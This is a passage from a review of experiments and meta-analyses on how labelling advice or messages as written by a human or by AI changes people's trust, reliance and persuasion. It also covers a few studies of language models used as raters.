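| Model's text, AI label | 3.87 | 3.78 |
| Human's text, human label | 4.01 | 3.67 |
| Human's text, AI label | 3.76 | 3.56 |

In the laboratory, who wrote the text affected trust more than the label did. People trusted the model's text 0.23 points more than the human text, and they trusted text with a human label 0.13 points more than text with an AI label. The model's text with an AI label still scored higher than human text with a human label.

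In the survey, by contrast, the label made a larger difference (0.22 points) than authorship (0.08 points). Sun and colleagues report the authorship effect as significant (p = 0.024), but only about 71 people read each author's text. A rough calculation that allows for this gives an interval from −0.05 to +0.21 for the authorship effect.

The two studies' results may differ because people in the laboratory could compare the authors' styles, while people in the survey could not. The difference could also be chance, because a gap of 0.10 between two effects is small for a study of 40 people. The data don't establish whether the author or the label matters more, but they do show that both can affect trust. Crediting the model's text to human professionals raised its score by 0.14 points in one study and 0.20 in the other.

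The trust score may also overstate the importance of authorship. Three of the 13 statements were about whether the text was clearly structured and easy to read and understand. Some participants said that AI gives simpler and better organised information, so the model's text may have gained points for clarity that have little to do with trust. A label is unlikely to change such answers, since Reis and colleagues found that labels did not affect how comprehensible people found advice.

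The laboratory study also recorded eye movements to test whether people read more closely when they think an AI wrote the text. In a direct comparison, participants looked at more points in the text when it was labeled as AI-written. But in a regression that also included the actual author, the label had no clear effect on this measure. The evidence that an AI label makes laypeople read health information more critically is therefore weak.

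### A human nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

The human sources in these experiments were mostly doctors. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) instead compared a licensed human nurse with two machines. In July 2025, they showed 1,502 American adults three stories in which a character asks for health advice. The adviser was "Nurse Dobson", who replied through an online patient portal; an "AI nurse" trained on medical data; or ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose tool. Each participant saw the same adviser in all three stories.

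One character wanted to lower their cholesterol and asked about eating eggs, another had chest discomfort and wondered whether to go to an emergency room, and the third was considering freezing her eggs. Participants rated how credible the advice was and whether the character should take it. The second rating measures what participants would recommend to someone else, which isn't quite the same as whether they would intend to rely on the advice themselves.

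| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| The character should take it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

In the cholesterol and chest-pain stories (the first two rows), the human nurse scored significantly higher than both machines on all three ratings. By a rough calculation, the nurse led by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations on credibility and by a little over 0.2 on whether the character should take the advice. Reis and colleagues found differences of similar size with physicians.

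Although the AI nurse was described as a medical specialist, it did no better than ChatGPT on any of these ratings. Hou and Jung's work, by contrast, suggests that people listen more to advisers with more expertise. Landrum and colleagues point out that each participant saw only one adviser and that ChatGPT was already familiar. People may also have assumed that a general chatbot knows plenty about medicine.

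Anyone who misidentified the adviser had to leave the survey immediately, and the researchers deleted their answers. The results therefore describe only people who noticed the label, and nobody can check whether more participants were excluded under one label than another.

### Advice that sounds wrong

Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. In the cholesterol story, the expected advice was to eat less saturated fat, while the surprising advice was to eat full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates. In the chest-pain story, the expected advice was to seek emergency care at once. The surprising advice was to treat acid reflux, because other details in the story made a heart attack unlikely. The researchers describe both kinds of advice as accurate, so the experiment didn't test whether people would follow wrong advice.

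People rated surprising advice 0.34 points less credible on average, about the same as the difference between the human nurse and the machines. Surprising advice also lowered ratings of whether the character should take the advice by 0.28 points, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for replacing the human nurse with a machine. The paper's claim that the message matters more than the source therefore holds for this second rating, but not for credibility.

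The content of the advice mattered most when the stakes were high. Surprising advice lowered the rating of whether to take it by 0.16 points in the cholesterol story and by 0.41 in the chest-pain story. This may be reasonable, because a needless trip to the emergency room does much less harm than an untreated heart attack. A reader who can't judge the diagnosis therefore has good reason to prefer the cautious advice from any source.

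The researchers found no sign that the human label helped more when the advice sounded wrong, as it might have if people deferred to a nurse's training. The nurse's lead was about the same for expected and surprising advice, although the data do not rule out a difference of up to roughly 0.2 points on the four-point scale.

The researchers also expected people to see an AI as less politically biased than a human. To test this, they wrote neutral, conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning versions of the advice in the story about egg freezing. Participants noticed the conservative slant and found that version less credible than the others, but they thought the AI advisers were just as biased as the nurse.

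Participants who were more skeptical about medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was only 0.18, so skepticism explained about 3% of the variation. The researchers measured skepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". They found no such pattern for ChatGPT. According to the abstract, skeptics also thought the human nurse less competent, but that correlation was −0.08 and could have been due to chance.

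Landrum and colleagues suggest that an AI nurse appeals to skeptics because it seems to have medical knowledge without belonging to the medical establishment. The finding was exploratory, and the experiment did not vary whether the AI was affiliated with a hospital. If the explanation is right, skeptics should lose their relative enthusiasm for an AI nurse when they read that their own hospital runs it.

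## Policy arguments and news comments under different labels

Unlike a diagnosis or a price forecast, an argument for paying college athletes predicts nothing, and a reader can reasonably reject it even if all its facts are right. It also contains no number for readers to move towards, so researchers can't calculate a weight on advice. Instead, they measure how far people's opinions change after reading the argument, or ask people how good its reasoning is. A change of opinion is the closest equivalent to reliance, while a rating of the reasoning is a judgment of the text and is more like a trust rating.

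### Messages about public policy

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured how much policy messages changed the opinions of 1,601 Americans. Each participant rated their agreement with one policy claim from 0 to 100, read a supporting message of about 100 words, and rated their agreement again. The four claims were that colleges should pay athletes salaries, that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts, that geoengineering is too risky to consider, and that importing drugs endangers safety and the domestic industry. The researchers chose topics that people seldom discuss so that participants would be open to persuasion. A 2025 preprint with the same title gives the materials and results in more detail.

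OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. One group read that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another that it came from "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy", and a third read nothing about the author.

| Average (0–100 scales) | Expert AI model | Policy expert | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support | 9.4 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
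| Perceived accuracy of the message | 63.5 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| Willingness to share it | 43.9 | 45.7 | 45.6 |

Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and no difference between labels was significant. After adjustment for topic and first answers, support was 1.04 points lower under the AI label than under the human label (95% interval −2.89 to +0.80). At the lower end of that interval, the AI label could have removed about 30% of the messages' average effect. Gallegos and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one.

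No group answered twice without reading a message, so part of the 9.74 points may come from people adjusting their answers because the researchers asked again. If so, the messages persuaded people less than that figure suggests, and a loss of 2.89 points would be an even larger share of their effect.

The comparison with no label is more relevant to laws that require labels on AI-written text, because human-written text would usually carry no label. The difference in that comparison was only 0.11 points (−1.73 to +1.96), so a loss of more than about 18% of the average rise is unlikely. But a label can't have much effect on people who already think an AI wrote the message, and 31% of the people who saw no label thought so. Only 39% thought a human had written it.

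*Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), Stanford HAI's policy brief on the experiment, refers to labels' "inability to affect persuasiveness", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The published paper is worded more carefully and includes the caveat that even a small effect could matter if a message reaches a large population.

### Dropping people who doubted the label

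Gallegos and colleagues repeated the analysis without the people who failed a manipulation check, and the gap between the AI and human labels grew to −1.82 points (−3.74 to +0.10, p = 0.063). The exclusions could have widened the gap on their own, so this result does not establish that the label matters more to people who believe it.

After participants had read the message and given their opinion, the check asked who they thought had written it and whether they had wondered about this before. They passed if their answer matched the label or if they hadn't wondered. Someone who saw the "policy expert" label but answered that an AI had written the message would still pass if they hadn't wondered about it before, so the paper's statement that 92% believed the labels is a little too strong.

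The exclusions removed 29 people from the AI group and 57 from the human group. (The preprint gives the second figure as 74, which doesn't fit its totals.) As in the auditor study, the remaining groups may not be comparable, because the check removed people in the human group who suspected, correctly, that an AI had written the message, and people in the AI group who thought a human had.

People's opinion of the message may also have affected their guess about its author. Suppose readers tended to credit a convincing message to a human and a weak one to an AI. The check would then remove unpersuaded people from the human group and persuaded people from the AI group. Both changes would make the human label look more persuasive, even if the label had no effect on anyone.

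The published results fit this pattern. No one was excluded from the unlabeled group, so it can serve as a baseline. After the exclusions, the human-label group's lead over that baseline rose from 1.16 to about 1.73 points, while the AI-label group went from 0.11 points ahead to 0.09 behind. Very roughly, this implies that the people excluded from the human-label group had moved about 5 points less than the rest of their group, and those excluded from the AI-label group about 4 points more than the rest of theirs. These estimates are based on few people, and a real effect of believing the label could produce the same pattern. The full-sample difference of −1.04 is therefore the better estimate of the label's effect.

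### Older participants

In the older half of the sample, support rose 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human label (−5.80 to −0.46). In the younger half, it rose 1.14 points more under the AI label, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants were 40 years old on average, so the older half probably included many people in their forties.

This is weak evidence that age matters. Gallegos and colleagues tested directly whether the label's effect changed with age, and the result was not significant (p = 0.073). They also examined political party, education, knowledge of the topic and experience with AI, but corrected for multiple tests only across the two age groups. Among older participants, the rise was 1.36 points smaller with the AI label than with no label, a difference that could also have been due to chance.

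### Comments with faulty reasoning

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when they asked people to judge reasoning. Their 505 American participants read 32 comments on news stories and rated how logically accurate each one was, from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a *fallacy*, an error in reasoning that can make a bad argument sound convincing. One commenter argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition.

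Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. People had written all the comments with help from an AI, so only the label "written by human with AI assistance" was accurate.

| Average rating (1–5) | No label | Human | AI | Human with AI assistance | AI with human assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic of fallacious comments | 2.40 | 3.35 | 2.53 | 3.37 | 2.59 |
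| Logic of sound comments | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.86 | 3.88 |
| Trust in the commenter | 2.83 | 3.69 | 2.93 | 3.39 | 3.06 |

The human label raised the rating of fallacious comments by 0.82 points compared with the AI label (rough 95% interval 0.66 to 0.99). Ratings of sound comments hardly differed between the two labels. As a result, people rated sound comments only 0.42 points above fallacious ones under the human label, compared with 1.28 points under the AI label and 1.47 with no label.

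Compared with no label, the human label made people less critical, while the AI label didn't make them noticeably more critical. The policy messages show a similar order, with the human label slightly ahead and the other two groups almost level, though those differences could be due to chance.

Participants who read that a human had written the comments, with or without AI assistance, finished about three minutes sooner than the others, or about six seconds sooner per comment. Nahar and colleagues think these participants relied on the label and checked the reasoning less. That is plausible, but the higher ratings could also explain the time difference, because someone who sees nothing wrong with a comment has no reason to linger. People may also be more forgiving of a person's offhand remark. Participants did not seem to notice that they were missing errors, since they were about equally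 confident in their ratings under every label.

People treated the two mixed labels very differently, although the labels differ only in who assists whom. Many described "human with AI assistance" as human ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" as AI ideas that a human had checked. By contrast, participants in Reis and colleagues' experiments on medical advice rated a physician working with an AI no higher than an AI alone.

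Excluding participants matters less here than it did for the policy messages. Nahar and colleagues asked people which label they had seen, not who they thought had written the comments, and 82% answered correctly. Analyzing only these 415 people removed almost equal numbers from the human and AI groups (13 and 14) and barely changed the averages for fallacious comments, which were 3.35 and 2.48.

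When participants ranked the five kinds of label, 461 ranked having no label last, although people who saw no label were the best at telling sound comments from fallacious ones. The effect of the human label needs replication because it is unusually large. It is about a fifth of the scale, whereas the radiologists studied by Gaube and colleagues rated advice only about a tenth of the scale higher when they thought a colleague had written it.

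### Why the two experiments differ

The results may conflict less than they seem to, because Nahar and colleagues found an effect only for comments with faulty reasoning, and the policy messages were probably closer to the sound comments. To produce them, the researchers asked GPT-4o for true evidence and a quotation from an expert, then corrected the errors. For example, the message about college athletes cites revenue figures and quotes a former basketball player who works as a sports analyst. A reader who wants a human authority can find one in the text, whatever the label says. But the message about social media relies partly on a survey in which 64% of Americans thought its effects mostly negative, which is close to the appeal to majority, one of the fallacies in Nahar and colleagues' experiment.

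Other evidence is mixed on whether argument quality changes the label's effect. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but that strong arguments partly offset this effect. The Debrief, a news site, describes a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in the news comments, where labels affected only the flawed texts and the AI label gave them no advantage over no label.

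The experiments also measured different outcomes, and people may change their rating of a text more easily than their opinion of a policy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) provides some support for this. In the study, 3,861 British adults read an article about a universal basic income, and half of them read at the end that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale (p < 0.001), but changed support for the policy by only −0.022 points, with a rough interval from −0.11 to +0.06. However, the study didn't measure support before people read the article, so the label may have had little effect on support because the article itself had persuaded hardly anyone.

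This can't be the whole explanation, because the labels on the policy messages didn't change ratings of accuracy either. Compared with no label, the AI label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.35 points out of 100 (interval −2.67 to +1.96). The British result is outside that interval, at a drop of about 4 points on the same scale. The results may differ because the American participants knew AI better. About four in five of them had used a chatbot, while 53% of those asked in Britain had heard at most a small amount about generative AI or weren't sure. Reading a short explanation of generative AI beforehand also reduced the effect of the British label, from roughly 0.24 to 0.08 points on the original British scale.

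*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a broader but less direct comparison, a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with almost 54,000 people. AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, but AI had less influence on people's stated intentions. An average over so many experiments can hide large effects in particular situations, such as when readers have to look for errors.

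Expertise may also matter. Both labels on the policy messages described the source as an expert, which could have made the human and the AI seem about equally competent, while the labels on the comments identified the source only as a human or an AI. Hou and Jung's account, in which people follow whoever seems more expert, can explain why the two expert labels had similar effects, but it explains less well why an anonymous human commenter should get so much more credit than an AI. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of "expert" from that of "AI", and suggest that "expert" may have more influence when it describes a human.

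The number of texts is a less likely explanation. Participants who judged policy arguments read one message, while those who judged comments read 32 and so had many more reminders of the label. If repetition had strengthened the label's effect, the effect should have been weaker for the first comments than for the last, but Nahar and colleagues found no significant effects of presentation order. Averaging 16 ratings per person makes a difference easier to detect but wouldn't create one of 0.82 points.

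An experiment could separate most of these explanations by attributing the same sound and fallacious arguments to an ordinary person, a human expert, an ordinary AI or an expert AI. Participants would rate the reasoning of some arguments and give their opinion before and after reading others. If the human labels raised ratings of fallacious arguments without making them more persuasive, much of the difference between the two experiments would be explained by what each one measured.

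### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to rate texts, and three papers from 2026 disagree about whether labels affect these ratings too. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate their trust in answers to health questions. All eight rated the same answers higher under a human label than under an AI label, and most of the differences were significant. The paper also reports ratings from 40 people, but the averages are identical to those in the laboratory study by Sun, Ma and colleagues, so this is almost certainly the same data. Nahar and colleagues gave their news comments to three models and found no significant difference in the ratings of logic between any two labels. But the overall effect of the labels was significant, and each model rated both sound and fallacious comments slightly lower under the AI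 label than under the human one, by 0.04 to 0.33 points. The task probably explains more of the disagreement than the choice of models, since two of the models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were in both studies, and the source is more relevant to whether a health answer deserves trust than to whether an argument is logical.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found that whether models favour human experts or algorithms also depends on how they are asked. When asked for trust ratings out of 100, eight models from 2024 rated human experts 5 to 31 points higher than algorithms. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from each source, with the outcomes, and asked which source to bet on. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Most models favoured the algorithm, often even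 when the human had the better record. In January 2026, the researchers repeated both tests with newer models, which rated the two sources about equally on average and were better at choosing the more accurate one.

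## Where the experiments agree and where they differ

The table lists the main experiments in which people saw the same advice under a human or a machine label. The last column shows what changed when the label named a human instead of a machine.

| Experiment | Participants | True source of the advice | Labels | Effect of the human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Önkal and colleagues (2009) | People forecasting stock prices | Identical forecasts for everyone | Human expert or statistical method | Much more reliance |
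| Logg and colleagues (photograph) | 202 adults | Average of earlier guesses | People or algorithm | Weight on advice 0.15 lower |
| Hou and Jung, first experiment | 47 online workers | Invented | Another worker or AI | Weight 0.12 lower |
| Hou and Jung, second experiment | 36 online workers | Invented | Experts or algorithm | Weight 0.13 higher |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, crowdworkers | 436 Americans | Average of about 50 people, partly altered | People or AI | Activation rate about 6 points lower in three tasks, 6 higher in one |
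| Vodrahalli and colleagues, dermatologists | 37 dermatologists | Image-recognition model | Human or AI | Activation rate almost identical, but very imprecise |
| Gaube and colleagues (2021) | 138 radiologists | Human experts | Radiologist or AI | Ratings 0.53 points higher out of 7; no significant effect on accuracy |
| Gaube and colleagues (2023) | 222 doctors | Human experts | Radiologist or AI | Ratings about equal; correct advice accepted less often when X-rays had no arrows |
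| Zhang | 118 students | GPT-3.5 | Expert or AI chatbot | Weight about 0.04 lower, not significant |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Dutch public and civil servants | Invented | Human expert or algorithm | No sign that people followed the algorithm more |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 military cadets | Invented | Human analyst or AI | Switching 0.4 points lower, not significant |
| Commerford and colleagues | 170 auditors | Invented | Human specialists or AI | Correction $8.6 million larger in one situation; $2.2 million larger in another, not significant |
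| Reis and colleagues, second experiment | 1,230 British adults | ChatGPT, edited by a physician | Physician or AI | Intended reliance at least 0.31 standard deviations higher; about as many saved a link |
| Shekar and colleagues | 100 adults | GPT-3 | Doctor or AI | Trust in accurate answers 0.45 points higher out of 5 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 Americans | GPT-4o | Policy expert or AI | Opinions moved 1.0 point more out of 100, not significant |
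| Nahar and colleagues | 505 Americans | People with AI help | Human or AI | Faulty reasoning rated 0.82 points higher out of 5; sound reasoning about equal |

When people rated the advice, the human label either raised the ratings or made no clear difference. Its effect on reliance was less consistent. People relied more on the supposed human in some experiments and more on the supposed machine in others. In many they relied on both about equally, but several of those results are so imprecise that they are only weak evidence of equal reliance.

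### The average preference for humans

The experiments use different units, so researchers convert the results to a common scale before averaging them. They usually use *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual responses. Suppose people rate an AI's advice 4.7 and a human's 5.0 on average, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then d = (4.7 − 5.0) / 1.5 = −0.20. A negative d means people responded better to the human.

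Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 such effects from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. The average was −0.21 (95% interval −0.29 to −0.14), a small difference in favour of the human. If one person saw the AI and another saw the human, the first would respond more favourably about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

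The average is also a poor guide to any particular experiment. *Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of the analysis, gives a *prediction interval* of −1.20 to 0.78, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar comparison should fall 95% of the time. That range includes strong preferences for either source.

Zehnle and colleagues write that resistance to AI is "often an artifact of how researchers study it" and shrinks in more realistic studies. The table shows how the average effect varies with some features of the studies.

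| Feature | Average d with it | Average d without it | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person sees both the human and the AI | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.04 |
| Researchers measured behaviour | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| Participants had a real incentive | −0.16 | −0.22 | 0.54 |
| Study took place in the field | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.80 |
| The human is an expert | −0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The AI has only limited autonomy | −0.05 | −0.28 | < 0.001 |

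The first row supports the claim. Seeing both sources, and so being able to compare them directly, seems to double people's preference for the human. Similarly, in the second experiment by Önkal and colleagues, only people who saw both kinds of source favoured the expert.

There is much weaker evidence that a study's realism affects resistance. Resistance was slightly smaller in studies that measured behaviour or used incentives and slightly larger in field studies, but all three differences could easily be due to chance. Only 21 of the 440 effects came from field studies, so the data reveal little about resistance in the field.

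The last row suggests that −0.21 overstates people's resistance to an AI that only gives advice. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis of 287 effects, found something similar. The overall average was −0.15, and people accepted an AI less readily when it carried out actions itself than when it only advised. That difference was 0.34 after adjustment for other features of the studies.

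### Capability and personalization

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, try to explain why the effects vary so much. They argue that people favour an AI only if they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't require *personalization*, or attention to what is unique about a person. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, predicting a product's sales meets both conditions, but diagnosing skin cancer doesn't meet the second, because patients want someone to consider their own circumstances even if the AI is at least as accurate.

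Qin and colleagues tested this on 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. When both conditions held, people preferred AI (average d = 0.27, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they preferred humans (average d = −0.50, 95% interval −0.63 to −0.37). If we picked one person who saw the AI and one who saw the human at random, the one who saw the AI would respond more favourably about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

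The paper's supplement breaks the results down further, in an analysis that divides tasks at the median rating for each condition.

| Type of task | Number of effects | Average d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, less need for personalization | 122 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.30) |
| AI more capable, more need for personalization | 56 | −0.36 (−0.53 to −0.20) |
| AI less capable, more need for personalization | 144 | −0.40 (−0.59 to −0.22) |
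| AI less capable, less need for personalization | 92 | −0.70 (−0.99 to −0.41) |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the account because they suggest that capability isn't enough when a task calls for personal attention. The last two rows are harder to explain. If a need for personalization puts people off AI, they should like AI least for personal tasks where it is also less capable, but the average for those tasks was less negative than for impersonal ones. The difference may be due to chance, since the intervals overlap and the gap is smaller in an analysis without eight outliers.

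Even for the tasks that suit AI best, an 80% prediction interval runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so some experiments on them should still find a preference for humans. Qin and colleagues also described tasks by how analytical or emotional they are, but no combination that included these ratings significantly predicted a preference for AI.

A more serious weakness is that coders, not the participants, rated capability and personalization for each of the 93 decision contexts that MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) mentions. The account is about what people think when they choose between a human and an AI, and the coders' opinions may be a poor substitute, particularly for experiments from the early 2000s. Participants in the same experiment can also disagree about whether a task is personal. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may see screening applications as routine while the applicants see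 it as very personal.

The two large syntheses also contradict each other about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people preferred AI more strongly when it was a physical robot than when it was an algorithm. Zehnle and colleagues found that resistance was by far the strongest to robots (−0.83, compared with −0.24 for algorithms), though the robot estimate comes from only 13 effects. The results evidently depend a lot on which studies researchers include and how they classify them.

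For the effect of source labels, the main problem is that neither synthesis recorded whether the human and AI advice was identical, so we can't tell how many of the studies held it constant. The closest measure in Zehnle and colleagues' data is whether the AI performed as well as the human. It did in 102 of the 440 effects, but two sources can perform equally well and still give different advice. Li and colleagues' inclusion criteria didn't require identical advice either. Of the experiments in the table at the start of this section, Qin and colleagues included only those by Logg and colleagues, Hou and Jung, and Vodrahalli and colleagues. Many of the other studies they included are about job interviews, restaurant service or self-driving cars, where nobody receives a prediction.

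### How much weight advice deserves

A label can change reliance even when people have no prejudice for or against machines, because they can infer from it how accurate the advice is likely to be. The expected size of this effect can be calculated with a standard rule for combining two estimates.

Assume that neither the person nor the adviser tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. The *error variance* of an estimate is its average squared error. If a person gives the advice a weight of w, the error variance of the final answer is:

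(1 − w)² × own error variance + w² × adviser's error variance

This is smallest when:

weight on advice = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

Suppose a person's own standard error is 10 (an error variance of 100), and they believe the adviser's is the same. The best weight is then 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.50. If a different label makes them believe the adviser's standard error is 8 (a variance of 64), the best weight rises to 100 / (100 + 64) = 0.61. This increase of 0.11 is close to the differences of 0.12 and 0.13 that Hou and Jung found in their first two experiments. A fairly small difference in believed accuracy could therefore explain a label effect of the usual size.

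People generally give advice less weight than this rule recommends, but they do respond to signs of quality. Bailey and colleagues examined many possible influences on weight on advice, including age, gender and culture, and only information about the adviser's quality independently predicted the overall weight. Under the same rule, their average weights imply that someone with a standard error of 10 acts as if the adviser's standard error were about 10.4 when the adviser is described as good, 13 when neutral and 15 when poor. These figures only translate the averages, since few people do such calculations and many ignore the advice altogether.

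The rule also shows that misjudging an adviser can add little error. If the adviser's standard error is 8, a person who gives the advice the ideal weight of 0.61 has a final standard error of 6.2. If the label misleads them into giving it a weight of 0.50, the error rises only to 6.4. At the typical weight of about 0.3, it is 7.4. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, note that simple averaging usually beats trying to pick the better of two estimates. For numerical estimates like these, using too little advice from anyone may therefore do more harm than preferring one label. A label could matter more in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to biopsy a lesion, because two conflicting opinions can't be averaged.

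If labels affect trust and reliance only by changing how accurate people believe an adviser is, they should matter less once people know the adviser's actual accuracy. People should also trust and rely on advice more when it is credited to the source they expect to do better at the task.

### Expert labels and types of task

The experiments agree most clearly that people's preference between a human and a machine depends on whether the human is an expert. Zehnle and colleagues found a preference for humans when the human was an expert (−0.27) but not otherwise (0.01). Logg and colleagues and Hou and Jung found a similar pattern in experiments with identical advice. The weighting rule predicts this, since "expert" suggests smaller errors.

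Calling a source an "expert" doesn't always give it an advantage. Zhang's "expert" did no better than the chatbot, perhaps because participants weren't told the expert's field. Expertise also can't explain why participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were so lenient towards faulty reasoning from an anonymous human.

The type of task matters too. MIT Sloan gives dating a painting as an example of a task for which people prefer AI. In the crowdworker tasks set by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people reacted more often to whichever source most of them expected to do better. Both the weighting rule and Qin and colleagues' capability-personalization account can explain this, but the experiment isn't an independent test of the latter because it is among the studies that Qin and colleagues analysed.

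The account fits stock forecasts less well. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) cites stock trends as a task for which people readily choose AI over human experts. Önkal and colleagues found the opposite in 2009, and Hanaki and colleagues found no clear preference for the algorithm.

Qin and colleagues could reply that people in those experiments didn't think the algorithm was more capable. They could say the same of the auditors, who worried more about the AI's expertise than about the specialists'. This may be right, but the account is hard to test if either missing condition can explain a preference for humans. Unless researchers measure people's views of both conditions before the experiment, almost any result will fit the account. Jackson Lu, a co-author of the paper, told MIT that other conditions matter too.

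The two explanations also overlap. An adviser that is right 80% of the time on average may do worse on unusual patients, so people who consider their own case unusual could accept that average and still reasonably expect less accurate advice from an AI that ignores the details. A need for personalization would then lower the accuracy they expect for themselves. Personalization could also matter for a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy, such as wanting to feel that somebody cares.

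### Stated accuracy, feedback and date

Telling people how accurate an adviser is does not reliably remove the effect of its label. In the crowdworker tasks, Hou and Jung's comparison of an AI with a worker, and one of the auditors' two situations, the researchers described both sources as similarly accurate, but the labels still made a difference.

Zehnle and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. When the AI performed as well as the human, the average effect was −0.23, in favor of the human. When the AI performed better, the effect was −0.11, not significantly different from zero. If only accuracy mattered, the first figure should be close to zero and the second should be positive. However, many of these effects measure feelings about an AI, and people can reasonably like one of two equally accurate advisers more.

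These results don't rule out the weaker prediction that stating accuracy reduces a label's influence. To test that prediction, researchers have to vary both the label and the information about accuracy. Horowitz and Kahn came close to this design by describing each source as either well tested or still in testing, but the human and AI labels had such similar effects that there was hardly any difference for the accuracy information to reduce.

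Feedback should convince people more than a description does. In Zhang's experiment, the adviser's record affected reliance more clearly than the label did. Feedback may also partly explain why people relied more on the experts in the later stock experiment by Hanaki and colleagues.

The original experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues fit this explanation poorly. Participants who watched a model outperform a human became less willing to bet on the model. Perhaps they learned from the model's errors that it was imperfect but gave too little weight to the human's larger errors. *Unrealistic optimism in advice taking* reports a different failure to learn, in which participants in three studies kept overestimating how accurately advisers predicted a stock's performance, despite repeated feedback. Feedback may therefore be slow to weaken a label's effect, especially if people start with high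 expectations.

Attitudes have also changed over time. Zehnle and colleagues report an average effect of −0.42 for 2015–2019 and −0.12 for the period from 2020, and Li and colleagues also found that acceptance has risen. This could explain some of the difference between the older and newer stock experiments. But date can't be the main explanation for all the differences, because the largest preference for a human label in the table comes from Nahar and colleagues' 2026 paper, and Logg and colleagues had found well before ChatGPT that people preferred an algorithm.

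The recent figures also suggest that something besides believed accuracy matters. Since 2020, people have on average judged an AI's competence or performance about as favourably as a human's (0.02), while feelings about AI (−0.17) and behavioural responses (−0.19) have remained somewhat negative. These averages come from partly different studies, so they don't show that the same people judged an AI competent and then avoided it. Yang and colleagues' online experiment on loan advice gives more direct support, because people's expectations about accuracy did not explain whose advice they followed. The newest studies that Zehnle and colleagues included date from 2023, so we can learn little from their figures about people who have since used chatbots for years.

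### Do labels affect ratings or decisions more?

In their first X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated advice lower when they thought an AI had written it, but were not detectably less likely to follow it. Jin, Yang and colleagues seem to report the reverse in their review, *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*. Decision-makers, who have to accept or reject a recommendation, generally preferred human advice, while bystanders, who only evaluate it, showed no significant preference, though the abstract gives no effect sizes. In an example from the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people are more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommends, but rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to act on it.

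Other meta-analyses also disagree about whether people's attitudes or their behaviour are more favourable to AI. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 943 effects from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms that serve customers. Customers tended to rate these machines lower than human staff but chose them or bought from them about as often. Li and colleagues found average effects of −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour. That difference was not significant on its own, but after adjustment for other features of the studies, behaviour was significantly less favourable to AI than attitudes were, by 0.27. Qin and colleagues also found a stronger preference for AI in attitudes than in behaviour.

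Much of this disagreement may come from what researchers count as behaviour. Li and colleagues count stated intentions to use an AI as behaviour, and they class only seven of their 287 effects as coming from a real-world setting. Gelbrich and colleagues count only actions and group intentions with perceptions. If people say they would avoid an AI but then use it anyway, including intentions will make behaviour look unfavourable to AI, while counting only actions will not.

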